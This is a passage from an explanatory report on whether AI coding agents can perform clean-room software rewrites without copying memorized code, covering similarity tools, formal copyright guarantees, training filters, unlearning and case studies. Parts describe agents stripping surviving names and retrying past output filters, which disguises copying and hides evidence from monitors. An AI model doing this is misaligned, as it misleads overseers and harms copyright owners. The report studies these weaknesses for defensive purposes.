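The researchers' stricter idea of independence is also hard to reconcile with compatibility. When agents received only a paragraph about a program's purpose, none of the 29 rewrites met the study's strict test of matching behavior. When they also received recorded inputs and outputs, 24 of the 29 matched on every test. Writing a compatible replacement requires learning a lot about how the original behaves, which copyright law allows.

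How good a clean room the procedure would make depends mainly on what the descriptions contain. The published prompts forbid the agent to record file names, the folder layout or the original project's name. They call for behavior, interfaces and the exact values that the behavior requires, which a human monitor would probably allow. But they also instruct the agent to divide the original into three to eight core modules and define how these fit together. If the agent follows the original's own division, the description could pass on protected structure.

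The last step would worry a monitor more. An agent receives a list of names and strings that survived from the original and removes them, unless the tests require them. In a clean room, the monitor would want to know how they got there. They may have been in the description, which would mean the inspection failed, or the model may have remembered them from training. Removing them lowers the similarity score without making the code any more independent, and it destroys evidence of what went wrong unless somebody keeps the list.

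### What a score can contribute to the legal test

A court can learn little from a low score about how a developer made a program, but the score can help it judge how much protected expression the new program contains, which was the question that decided *Altai*. If JPlag finds no long matches, the rewrite probably contains few passages that follow the original statement by statement. That result is useful to a developer even if they had the original open throughout.

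A low score is still only partial evidence of independence, because JPlag could give one to a rewrite that keeps the original's protected structure but changes the code inside each part. JPlag also ignores names and comments, so a rewrite could copy the comment about nonsense in the date function without affecting its score.

A small but important copy can also produce a low score. If two 60,000-token programs share a 600-token passage, the score is 2 × 600 / 120,000, or 1%. Those 600 tokens might be boilerplate or the original's most inventive algorithm. Courts applying the *Altai* test consider how important the copied part is to the original program, so a reviewer has to read the matching passages as well as the score.

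Moumoula and colleagues regard a high similarity score as evidence of copying, which is usually right for long matches. But JPlag does not filter out code that compatibility or efficiency requires, so a court could find that much of the matching code is unprotected.

### Neither study tests memory on its own

Neither Moumoula and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested a rewrite in which the old code could reach the agent only through training. In the study by Moumoula and colleagues, the original code was in the agent's workspace. The researchers say they cannot separate what an agent read there from what its model remembered, and they ran no agents from a specification alone.

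*Launder-Bench* hides the source while the agent writes the new code, but the description the agent works from could still contain details of the source. The originals also include very well-known projects such as Django and NumPy, which the models had probably seen in training. A name that survives in the rewrite could therefore have come from the description or from training. Comparing these rewrites with rewrites of projects published after the model's training ended would help to separate the two, but *Launder-Bench* does not make that comparison.

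The closest evidence is about single functions. Moumoula and colleagues cite an experiment by Colombo and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write more than 70,000 Java methods from the opening lines and documentation of copyleft code, then used JPlag to compare the results with the originals. The model was more likely to reproduce the original when given more of the surrounding code, and asking it not to copy had no reliable effect. A clean-room specification should not include surrounding code, so the risk may be lower in a clean-room rewrite.

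A model's memory of a library is usually incomplete, so a rewrite influenced only by memory would probably score lower than one written with the source open. A low score would therefore be even less useful for ruling out the influence of memory. JPlag could still catch a long passage that the model reproduced closely, but it would be much less likely to catch the functional memorization that Meeus and colleagues found, in which a model reproduces a function's logic in different code.

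Gurioli and colleagues built a tool that searches a model's training data for the source of a piece of generated code. It first uses a language model to find the 100 most similar files, then compares their fingerprints with those of the generated code. This makes it practical to search very large collections. But the researchers limited the tool to exact copies and copies with changed names, because more heavily altered code may combine many sources. The tool also needs access to the training data, which the developers of most commercial models keep secret.

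## Can separation be defined and proved for a trained model?

Computer scientists have defined a clean room mathematically for a trained model, and one of them has proved that a known training method can meet the definition. But the proof assumes that at most one item in the training data derives from any given copyrighted work. That assumption fails for a popular open-source library, because the training data contains many forks and copies of it.

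A proof is appealing because it would cover a model's outputs in advance, whereas a failed attempt to extract memorized code or a low similarity score proves little.

### Comparing the model with a safe one

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed the first such definition, near access-freeness (NAF). NAF compares the real model with a "safe" model that never trained on a particular copyrighted work. Counterfactual memorization makes a similar comparison but tests one passage at a time, whereas NAF limits every possible output.

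As before, *p*(*y* | *x*) is the real model's probability of giving output *y* to prompt *x*, and safe(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for a model that never trained on a copyrighted work *C*. The real model is *k*-near access-free if, for every work, prompt and output:

```
p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x)
```

If *k* is 0, the two models behave identically. Each increase of 1 in *k* doubles how much likelier the real model may be to give a particular output. Because the limit holds for each output, it also holds for all the outputs that would count as copies of *C*, taken together:

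```
p(copy) ≤ 2^k × safe(copy)
```

Suppose *k* is 10 and the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing something substantially similar to the work by accident. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the real model's chance is at most 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million.

Vyas and colleagues expect the safe model's chance of producing a work to shrink exponentially with the work's length. A fairly large *k* can therefore still protect a long source file, but even a small *k* does little for a ten-line function that any model might write by chance. No value of *k* protects a work if the user pastes it into the prompt and asks for a copy, because the safe model would copy it too. Vyas and colleagues accept this result and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

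### Building a model that meets the definition

Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train a model on each half, because training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would be far too expensive. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. They then combine the two models by giving each output the lower of its two probabilities and scaling the results so they add up to 1.

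In this simplified example, each model has memorized one function from its own half of the data:

| Output | First model | Second model | Lower probability | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function memorized from the first half | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Function memorized from the second half | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| An ordinary function | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each model copies half the time, but the combined model never does. It is at most twice as likely as either model to produce any given output, so *k* is 1. In general, *k* for a prompt is at most log₂(1/*Z*), where *Z* is the sum of the lower probabilities before scaling, so the guarantee is weaker when the two models agree less.

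Vyas and colleagues tried this on small language models, and the combined models predicted text slightly better than the models they came from. In another experiment, they added many copies of two pictures to the training data of an image model, which then often reproduced them. After they applied a related method, none of 2,000 sampled images was a copy.

Near access-freeness (NAF) restricts only what the model produces. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could still meet the definition if its weights contained the entire training set, so NAF would not settle whether the weights themselves are a copy.

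### How a model can meet the definition and still copy

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy NAF and still reproduce its training data word for word. One reason is that *k* limits each answer separately. Suppose the training data is a long string of zeros and ones, each prompt asks for one digit, and the safe model answers by flipping a fair coin. Even a *k* of 0.1 allows the real model to give the correct digit 53.6% of the time. One answer reveals little, but if a user repeats the prompt about a thousand times, the more common answer will be correct about 99% of the time. A user can recover the whole dataset by doing this for every digit with enough repeats.

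With *k* at 10, as in the earlier example, the guarantee fails much sooner, because each additional prompt can multiply the limit by another 1,024. After three prompts the combined factor exceeds a billion, so a safe chance of one in a billion gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out.

NAF can also fail on a single prompt that describes the work's ideas. Cohen imagines a training algorithm that stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. The model returns the stored work when a prompt matches its description, and otherwise responds normally.

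Suppose a developer applies the splitting method to this algorithm. The model whose half contains the work returns it with certainty, and the other model has, say, a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. The first model gives every other output a probability of zero, so only the work remains after the method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output. Scaling then raises the work's probability from one in a billion to 1. The inequality still holds, because *k* for this prompt is about 30 and 2^30 times one in a billion is about 1, but a limit of about 1 does not prevent the combined model from reproducing the work.

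No developer would add such a table on purpose, so the proof shows what the definition permits, not how real models behave. Cohen also describes an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model that had been trained repeatedly on a particular picture. Despite a NAF-style filter, the picture's original caption produced an infringing image in 0.40% of single attempts, and in 13.64% of cases when the attacker could try repeatedly and keep the closest match. With optimized prompts, the figures rose to 8.52% and 77.36%. The researchers had changed the filter somewhat, so Cohen considers the results strong evidence of a weakness rather than a definitive test.

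Cohen calls a training algorithm "tainted" if a fixed procedure can use the trained model to copy from the training data more than 99% of the time. The procedure must work for any training data, and it is given only the ideas of a work in that data. Anyone who follows such a procedure is blameless, because nobody could know the wording of the works in every possible dataset. NAF allows tainted training, so Cohen concludes that NAF cannot guarantee copyright protection.

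### What this means for a coding agent

It seems reasonable to infer that a clean-room rewrite runs into both problems, although Cohen's proofs are not about coding agents. A specification describes the original's ideas, and prompts that do this defeat the splitting method. The agent may also send the model hundreds of such prompts during the job.

A developer therefore could not rely on a NAF guarantee to rule out copying, even if the company behind the model offered one. The agent will not necessarily copy, but a more detailed specification might increase the risk because it identifies the original more precisely.

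### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's own definition applies to the finished work rather than to individual answers. It counts everything outside the model as the "user", which in a rewrite would include the developer, the specification and the software that runs the agent.

For each copyrighted work, Cohen imagines the same user doing the same job with a different model. The training algorithm is the same, but the training data no longer include the work or anything derived from it. This imaginary setting is the clean room, and the definition has two parts:

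- A user is β-blameless if their chance of copying in the clean room is at most β (beta). This covers the removed work and any other copyrighted work that the training data gave no access to.
- A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a chance of at most κ (kappa) of copying any copyrighted work with the real model.

For example, suppose β is one in a million and κ is one in a thousand. Then anyone whose chance of copying in the clean room would be at most one in a million has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of copying with the real model.

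The definition applies only to the final result, so the number of prompts doesn't matter. It also allows the user to know all of the original's ideas. Cohen proves that the definition excludes tainted training if authors can express the same ideas in many sufficiently different ways. This assumption is safe for novels and large programs but less safe for a short function.

The definition also distinguishes between code an agent remembers from training and code it obtains while working. An agent that looked up the original would probably do so in Cohen's imaginary clean room too, so the user would not be blameless. The same is true if the specification contains protected code. The guarantee covers only copying that results from training, so a developer would still need a sandbox and a monitor.

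The weak point is β, which Cohen admits nobody can check, not even the user. Cohen conjectures that a careful person could keep β to one in a million or one in a billion, mainly because people create original work all the time despite constant exposure to other people's. We have no comparable experience with agents that write thousands of lines to match an existing program's behavior.

### Differential privacy

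Researchers developed differential privacy to let people publish results from sensitive data without revealing much about any individual. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one item from the training data hardly changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. Formally, let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ by one item, and let *S* be any set of possible models:

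```
P(Train(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(D′) is in S) + δ
```

Here *e* is about 2.718, and a smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. If ε is 2, one item can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to train a model with differential privacy. At each training step, the algorithm calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set limit, and adds random noise to the total. This limits how much any single example can influence the model.

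Because the guarantee applies to the trained model, it also covers anything people later do with that model. A user can send a million prompts without weakening the guarantee, so it avoids the first problem with NAF.

Cohen proves that differentially private training is (κ, β)-clean if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it is, or derives from, any given copyrighted work. If the data give access to *N* copyrighted works, the guarantee is:

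```
κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ
```

Removing one copyrighted work from a golden dataset removes only one item, so a blameless user's chance of copying that work with the real model is at most *e*^ε × β + δ. Adding up this limit for all *N* works gives the whole formula except for one β, which covers works that the training data gave no access to.

The result is weak for large datasets. In Cohen's example, ε is 5 and *N* is 200,000, so the limit on κ is about 30 million times β, ignoring δ. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying (κ = 0.1). Cohen says this requires a β of about one in a million, but the formula gives about three in a billion. With a β of one in a million, the limit on κ would be above 1, so it wouldn't constrain the risk.

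Cohen describes the theorem as mostly of theoretical interest but thinks it could be improved. It adds up the risk over every work, which is too pessimistic because most works have nothing to do with the user's project. Someone rewriting an encoding detector is unlikely to copy a video game by accident. Including only the works with related ideas might make *N* much smaller, though Cohen has not proved this version of the theorem.

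### Would a popular library pass the golden test?

A widely used library would fail the test by a wide margin. Most of its code also appears in its forks, its successive releases, the copies that other projects bundle, and any translations into other programming languages. A golden dataset could include only one of these. It also could not include both Mozilla's detector and chardet's earliest version, which Pilgrim translated from it, even though the licence permitted the translation.

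If several copies remain, differential privacy still gives some protection, but it weakens very quickly. Imagine removing the copies one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of *e*^ε, so *m* copies can change it by *e*^(*m*ε). The table uses an ε of 2 and a β of one in a billion, and ignores δ:

| Items derived from the work | Largest possible factor | Limit on the chance of copying that work |
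|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | About 7 in a billion |
| 5 | About 22,000 | About 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | About 485 million | About 49% |
| 1,000 | A number with 869 digits | No limit |

A model trained on 1,000 copies won't necessarily reproduce the library, but the theorem no longer gives any assurance that it won't.

Removing the extra copies is difficult. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) cites research that found some examples more than 60,000 times in datasets whose creators had supposedly removed duplicates. To build a golden dataset, the developer must also find modified and translated versions. Software detectors are poor at this, as the tests on rewritten repositories showed.

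NAF has the same difficulty. Vyas and colleagues show that if a work appears in *m* items, their method may need *m* + 1 models, each trained on a separate part of the data. For a library with 3,000 copies, that could mean 3,001 models. Two would be enough if the developer could find every copy and put them all in the same half of the data, but in that case the developer could also delete them.

### Private training in practice

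Google has trained a one-billion-parameter language model with differential privacy from the start, using an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the standard 50-token extraction test, run on about a million training passages, detected no memorization in this model, even counting approximate matches. The test detected memorization in every ordinary Gemma model used for comparison.

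The formal guarantee is narrower than this result might suggest, because it applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate items. A source file of about 5,000 tokens would span at least five sequences, so even one copy would belong in the second row of the table above. The training process could also sample the same document up to seven times.

*VaultGemma* also shows how much private training can reduce a model's performance. The model is roughly as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier, which is far less capable than it would need to be to rewrite a library. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

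Private training takes more computation partly because it calculates and limits the effect of each training example separately. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training protects against someone who has the model's weights, whereas users of a commercial model usually see only its outputs. A clean-room rewrite may not need such strong protection, but NAF's weaker protection has the problems Cohen identified.

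Cohen thinks it would be expensive but feasible to create a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items. That is far too small to train a large model from scratch but may be enough to finetune one. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) finetunes a code-completion model with differential privacy, which could help a company keep its own code from leaking through the model. It would not help with a public library the model had already memorized, because private finetuning does not erase what a model learned earlier, as the VaultGemma team points out.

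A newer method, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), revives the NAF approach. It combines a capable model with a safe one and limits how far each token's probabilities can move from the safe model's. The safe model trains only on public-domain and openly licensed text. That makes sense for novels, but an open-source library may count as openly licensed, so the safe model could have trained on the program the developer wants to rewrite.

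Cohen also proposes using the number of times a work appears in the training data to decide who should pay when a model copies it. The model's provider would pay if the work appeared too often, which experts could check during a lawsuit. The provider would therefore often be responsible for copying from a popular library. This is a proposal, not a description of current law.

### The legal objections

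Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that NAF is based on a misunderstanding of what copyright law means by access. Independent creation is lawful, but someone who copied a poem cannot defend themselves by saying they "would have copied the work from somewhere else". At best, NAF shows that a model without access would probably have behaved similarly to the real model, which did have access.

Cohen agrees that this defence would fail. If an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the model had access to that work, and a proof about another model doesn't change that. Cohen thinks these guarantees are useful only because they make substantially similar outputs unlikely.

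*Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) makes a related distinction between predicting infringement and judging it. A company deciding whether to use a model can reasonably care that it rarely copies. But a judge who has both programs can see how similar they are, so it doesn't matter how unlikely that similarity was.

NAF could still affect a trial by making similarity weaker evidence of access. Suppose a court thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a work, and NAF ensures that training on the work makes any output at most 1.1 times as likely. Even a very close match could then raise the court's estimate to at most about 52%. Chiba-Okabe finds this ethically questionable because it can help conceal what a model trained on. The weaker evidence would matter less for a famous library, whose owner can usually prove access in other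 ways.

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both NAF and differential privacy are too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. They are too strict because they limit the influence of a whole work, including the ideas and methods that copyright does not protect. For example, if an unusual algorithm appears in only one half of the training data, the combined model would rarely use it, although anyone may lawfully write their own version.

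They are too lenient because an author's expression can reach a model through other people's works. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, which Andy Warhol used as the basis for 16 portraits. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still produce an image that infringes Goldsmith's copyright. Code has the same problem, since a model can learn a library from its forks even if the developer removes the original from the training data.

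Cohen accepts both points but considers the second far more serious, because a guarantee that is too lenient fails to prevent copying, while one that is too strict only makes the model less useful. This is why Cohen requires golden data. Cohen also leaves it to the law to define ideas and substantial similarity, whereas Scheffler, Tromer and Varia tried to express substantial similarity mathematically in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022).

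This is a good answer to the charge that Cohen is trying to replace copyright law with a formula. But whoever prepares the training data would have to do the hardest legal work, which is deciding which programs derive from which others.

Haviv and colleagues, including several of the same critics, later recommended asking whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original. They treat the answer as one piece of evidence, along with factors such as whether the output resembles protected expression, and not as a definition of infringement. A developer could try to answer the question for a particular rewrite by giving the same specification to a model that had never trained on the original or its copies.

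## Can the rewrite be given to a model that has never seen the original?

A developer can sometimes find a model that has never seen the original. This is easiest when the original is recent and was written after the model's training ended. A closed-source original is also promising, because its source code was probably never in the training data. Old, popular open-source libraries are much harder. For those, a developer can look for a model trained on filtered data, try to remove the memorized code from a model, block that code as the model produces it, or hire a human programmer instead.

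### Programs whose source code is secret

On 3 October 2026, the software engineer Brandon Thomas announced ArtCraft, a project that offers open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite* (Leong, 2026) reports that Thomas built them with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released 11 days before the announcement.

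ArtCraft's website describes the programs as clean-room reimplementations. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, takes this to mean that they were built from public specifications and observation of Adobe's software, without any of Adobe's code or artwork. PhotoCraft, the replacement for Photoshop, uses Adobe's published specification for PSD, Photoshop's file format. But Guadamuz points out that we don't know how much of the code Claude generated, how closely Thomas guided it, or whether the process would stand up to scrutiny.

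Leong writes that Thomas used AI to "reverse-engineer" Adobe's suite, which could mean watching the programs run or decompiling them. Decompiled code in an agent's context window would taint the agent almost as badly as the source code would. Decompiling is also a realistic possibility. Claude Opus 5.5 is reasonably good at reading decompiled code and rewriting the logic in another language, according to its reply when Guadamuz asked about its abilities, though it is much less reliable with large, heavily optimized programs. Whether Thomas decompiled Adobe's programs could be checked in the session logs.

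Even without decompilation, a model may know a good deal about a closed program. Manuals and tutorials describe what the program does, which is mostly what a specification should contain. Old source code is a greater concern. The Hacker News post *Adobe Photoshop 1.0 Source Code (1990)*, by tosh, links to the Computer History Museum's page on the first version of Photoshop, so anyone can get that version's source code, including companies that collect training data. Little of that code is likely to matter to a program that imitates today's Photoshop.

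The most important exposure is probably to open-source programs that do the same job. The *Contributing* page of psd-tools, a Python library that reads PSD files, calls Adobe's specification "far from complete" and partly inaccurate. Anyone working from the specification has to fill the gaps by experimenting with files or using what other programmers have worked out. A model trained on public code has probably seen psd-tools, which has an MIT licence, and the image editor GIMP, which is under the GPL. If the model followed GIMP's code closely, the result could infringe GIMP's copyright even if it contained none of Adobe's code.

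The image editor Paint.NET presents the same problem. Its developer wanted it to run on Wine, but Wine's version of Direct2D, Microsoft's 2D graphics library, was too incomplete. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the developer says Claude wrote a "clean-room reverse-engineered rewrite" of Direct2D. Wine's unfinished version is public and under the LGPL, so Claude may have trained on it. The developer also says he cannot possibly review the 180,000 lines Claude produced, so he probably wouldn't notice if some of them followed Wine's code.

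When the original code is secret, a rewrite is harder to check because outsiders can't run JPlag against the original. Adobe could compare its own source code with ArtCraft's, but Thomas can't make that comparison to clear himself. He could compare ArtCraft with GIMP and psd-tools. Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter, since Claude told Guadamuz that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training.

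The other drawback is lower quality, at least so far. Thomas first projected roughly 100% parity with Adobe's programs within a month, then said the project was "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are “Not Anywhere Close”* (2026). According to the project's own roadmap, it was 45% ready for real work and would need an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours of agent time to reach full parity, or 96 to 171 days for one agent working around the clock.

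Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tested the programs and found that PhotoCraft could do basic and moderate image editing but was unreliable with complex PSD files. One would expect an incomplete specification to cause problems there. The replacements for After Effects and InDesign had many of the familiar commands but still failed when used for professional work.

### Rebuilding a program from the screen

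A developer can reduce an agent's exposure further by letting it see only what a user sees. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) tested how well this works on 28 websites and 26 Android apps. The agent received screenshots and could click, swipe and type. It could not read the program's files, network traffic or underlying page structure, a limit enforced by software rather than by instructions. The agent chose what to explore, then built its own version.

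The researchers had written 1,446 requirements that the agents never saw. Each described a task, such as creating an object and finding it again in another view. An AI judge operated the finished replica and gave full credit for a working task, half for a partly working one, a quarter for a placeholder and nothing for a broken one. The main comparison covered 42 of the 54 applications:

| System | Average score | Requirements fully reproduced |
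|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 0.530 | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek Harness with V4.1-Flash | 0.472 | 18.9% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.362 | 13.5% |
| Codex with GPT-6-Sol | 0.352 | 13.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 5.2% |

The agents did poorly partly because they didn't explore enough. A second judge found evidence that Kimi K3 had reached, at least in part, only 37.7% of the requirements. Its average credit on those requirements was only 0.598, so it also had trouble building what it had seen. Each system had one attempt at each application, and stronger models may do better.

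Agents did much better on ProgramBench, where GPT-6.1 Sol passed about 80% of the tests on average. The scores aren't directly comparable, but ProgramBench agents had documentation and could run a command-line program any number of times. A specification written from the screen alone will probably miss behavior that users rarely trigger.

*SWE-Recreation* is not a clean-room test, however. Some of the apps are open source, including the media player VLC and the flashcard program AnkiDroid, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the target apps may have been in the models' training data. The agents also had network access while they wrote the replicas. A clean room would require blocking the network at that stage too, and using a model that had not memorized the app's source.

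### Programs newer than the model

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. If the original first appeared after that date, the model can't have memorized it, and the developer only has to control what enters the context window.

Even if the model has never seen the original, a clean-room rewrite can go wrong when the people directing the model have access to the code. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked in March 2026, and programmers soon published versions in Python and Rust, often calling them clean-room implementations. A model trained before the leak would not have learned the files from it, but the people directing the agents could read them.

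*From Claw Code to Clean Room*, a software practitioner's guide that calls the leaked program "Claw Code", describes how exposure to leaked source can affect the new code. An engineer reads the source and remembers its structure, special cases and naming habits. They then ask an agent for "the same flow", or paste in a snippet, and the agent writes code that follows choices nobody would make by accident. Adding more agents doesn't help if the same person directs them all.

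The guide does not judge any particular rewrite, and one of the repositories it mentions belongs to an account with the same name as the site that published the guide. Its warning signs are still useful to a monitor. They include prompts that ask for the same internal modules, commit messages that use names from the leaked source, and tests of behavior that no public document describes. The guide also warns that a complete prompt log proves little if someone derived the specification from the leak. A leaked program raises the trade-secret problem that Altai faced as well.

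A cutoff date before the original's release also rules out a model having seen the code only if that code was new. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 before Blanchard released version 6.0.0 of chardet, but that version kept much of the old detection code. Someone relying on the date would have to check that the original is not a revision, translation or fork of older code.

Companies' stated training cutoffs can be vague, and a company may add newer material in later stages of training. Models with downloadable weights offer better proof. If a model's weights came out before the original code existed, and the developer runs exactly that file, the model cannot have trained on the original. An outsider can easily confirm this by comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with a dated public record.

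This approach becomes less useful over time. Once a new library becomes popular, later models will train on it, and the developer will have to keep using an older, weaker model. The approach doesn't help at all with chardet, because that library dates from 2006.

### Models trained on filtered code

A company could train a model only on code under permissive licences. Such a model should not have seen a GPL or LGPL library, though it could have memorized MIT-licensed ones.

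Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) did something similar with text and code in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They trained two models, called Comma, entirely on public-domain and openly licensed material. Comma performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which Meta released in 2023. That was a good result for the data and computing power used, but a model at that level could not carry out a long rewrite on its own. A larger model trained on similarly filtered data would be more capable, but the lack of most of the web and much public code would still limit it.

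The filter also has to find every copy of the original, which is harder when a library has been copied often, and repeated copies also make a library easier to memorize. For example, pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages, has an MIT licence but included a copy of chardet for years. A filter that checks only each project's main licence would miss that copy. One that checks every file could catch it by the LGPL notices in chardet's files, but would miss a copy whose notice someone had deleted, or a translation into another programming language. Kandpal and colleagues call the reposting of work under a licence the poster had no right to grant "license laundering", and say it is hard to detect.

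The choice of which licences to allow also matters. The first release of The Stack (2022), a large collection of code for training models, counted the LGPL as permissive. The next version excluded LGPL code. A model trained on the first release could have learned chardet from chardet's own files, even though the dataset was filtered by licence.

For a single library, a more precise method would be to search the training data for the library and its variants, delete them, and train a new model on the rest. This would keep nearly all the useful data, but only the model's developer could do it, and they would have to train a large model from scratch for each library, or at least for each batch of libraries. If the developer published the training data, an outsider could check the result by searching it with a tool like the one Gurioli and colleagues built, although the search would miss deeper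 rewrites.

Some evidence suggests that filtering training data has a lasting effect. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. The models could still use the information if it was in the prompt, so filtering would not replace a sandbox. However, the experiment removed a whole subject, and a programming library overlaps far more with the material a coding model needs.

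A filtered model can also pick up the original later. Developers often finetune one model on another's output, and if that other model had memorized the library, it could pass some of the code on.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if certain text had been left out of its training, without repeating the whole training. A common method reverses the usual training on that text, adjusting the weights to make each correct token less probable, while training the model normally on other text to preserve its general ability.

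Much of what a model seems to have forgotten through unlearning can return. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, using news articles and books. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge. After quantization to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding often cancelled the change.

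Further training can also bring knowledge back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly unlearned. The models then regained 88% of their earlier accuracy on other facts that were not in the retraining data. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when finetuning on one author brought back other authors' books, though their experiments did not test unlearning.

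A developer doing a rewrite would not normally quantize or finetune the model after unlearning, so the model might not reproduce the old code. But it would be hard to argue that a model had never seen a program if a routine change to its weights could make it reproduce that program. Unlearning the program's text might also leave functional memorization in place.

Only someone with the weights can apply unlearning, so users of most commercial models would need the company to do it. Unlearning, like filtering, also requires collecting the library's forks and copies. Testers should repeat their extraction tests after quantizing and finetuning the model, but even then a failed extraction would not prove that the code was gone.

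### Blocking matches in the output

An output filter checks what the model produces without changing the model. GitHub Copilot, for instance, has a setting that compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. If they match, Copilot withholds the suggestion.

Such a filter takes little compute and can stop the most obvious copying, but it can't stop a model from following the original in slightly different words. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that blocked every verbatim match with the training data. Small changes to a prompt's style still got near copies past it, and sometimes the original prompt did too. Renaming `bits` in the date function from the first section could defeat a filter that looks only for exact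 matches.

A filter may even make a rewrite harder to judge. If the filter rejects a passage and the agent keeps trying until one is accepted, the agent is in effect disguising the code. The finished program will have a low similarity score, and nobody will see the rejected passage that revealed the problem. Launder-Bench's last step, which removed surviving names and strings, had the same defect.

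For a developer who has the original, the filter works better as an alarm. A monitor outside the agent's sandbox compares each new file with the original and records every match. The developer can ignore matches on boilerplate or on values in the specification. A long match on anything else is good evidence that the model memorized the original, and the monitor should take the model off the job instead of asking it for another version. Finding no matches would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't copied more loosely.

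### A human implementer

The remaining option is to have AI study the original and a person write the new code. An agent drafts the specification and writes tests of the original's behavior. A monitor checks the specification, and then a programmer who has never seen the original writes the replacement, as at Compaq.

This removes the model's memory from the implementation team, provided the programmer doesn't use an AI assistant. Even automatic code completion could reproduce the memorized original a few lines at a time, so the company should control the programmer's tools as well as their reading. It can check for exposure with the questionnaires and signed assurances that clean rooms already use, though people can forget what they have read, as Michael Bolton's case suggests. If the library is very popular, a programmer who hasn't read its code may be easier to find among people who work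 in another language.

Writing the code by hand gives up most of the speed that made AI rewrites attractive. Claude rewrote chardet in five days, a job that Blanchard expected to take months by hand. Nobody is likely to write 180,000 lines by hand to get one image editor running on Wine. But the expense may be reasonable for a company with a lot at stake. Reed Smith gives the example of a bank whose old COBOL software comes from a supplier that has closed or keeps raising its fees.

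Having a human write the code also avoids the doubt Fontana raised about chardet, which was whether anyone can attach licence terms to code written almost entirely by AI.

### The options compared

| Option | What it keeps out | Main cost or limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source original | The original's source, unless it leaked or someone decompiled it | The model may follow open-source competitors; results are still incomplete | Session logs; comparison with competitors' code. Only the owner can compare the original |
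| Rebuilding from the screen | Source and program files in the context window | Misses much of the program's behavior; leaves the model's memory intact | Sandbox settings and logs |
| Model older than the original | Everything the original introduced | Works only for new code; the model falls behind | Dated hash of the weights, plus a search for older versions of the code |
| Model trained on permissive code | Most copyleft code | Weaker models; copies inside other projects can get through | Search of the training data, if public |
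| Model retrained without the library | The library and every variant the search finds | A new training run, which only the model's developer can do | Search of the training data, if public |
| Unlearning | Some recall of the original | Knowledge can return; needs access to the weights | Extraction tests, repeated after quantization and finetuning |
| Output filter | Close textual matches | Misses looser copying and can hide evidence of memorization | Log of every match |
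| Human implementer | The model's memory, if the programmer uses no AI tools | Months of work for a program of any size | Questionnaires, signed assurances and records of tools used |

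## Who has to prove what, and how are projects and lawmakers responding?

The owner of the original code has to prove infringement. The rewriter does not have to prove that a clean room worked, but will need evidence of independent creation once the owner has shown access and enough similarity. For an AI rewrite, some of that evidence is in the training records of a company that may not be part of the lawsuit.

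Some open-source projects have shifted the burden of proof to the people who submit code. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to describe their training data, but not in enough detail to identify individual repositories.

### What the owner has to prove

In an American court, the plaintiff has to show it is more likely than not that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression.

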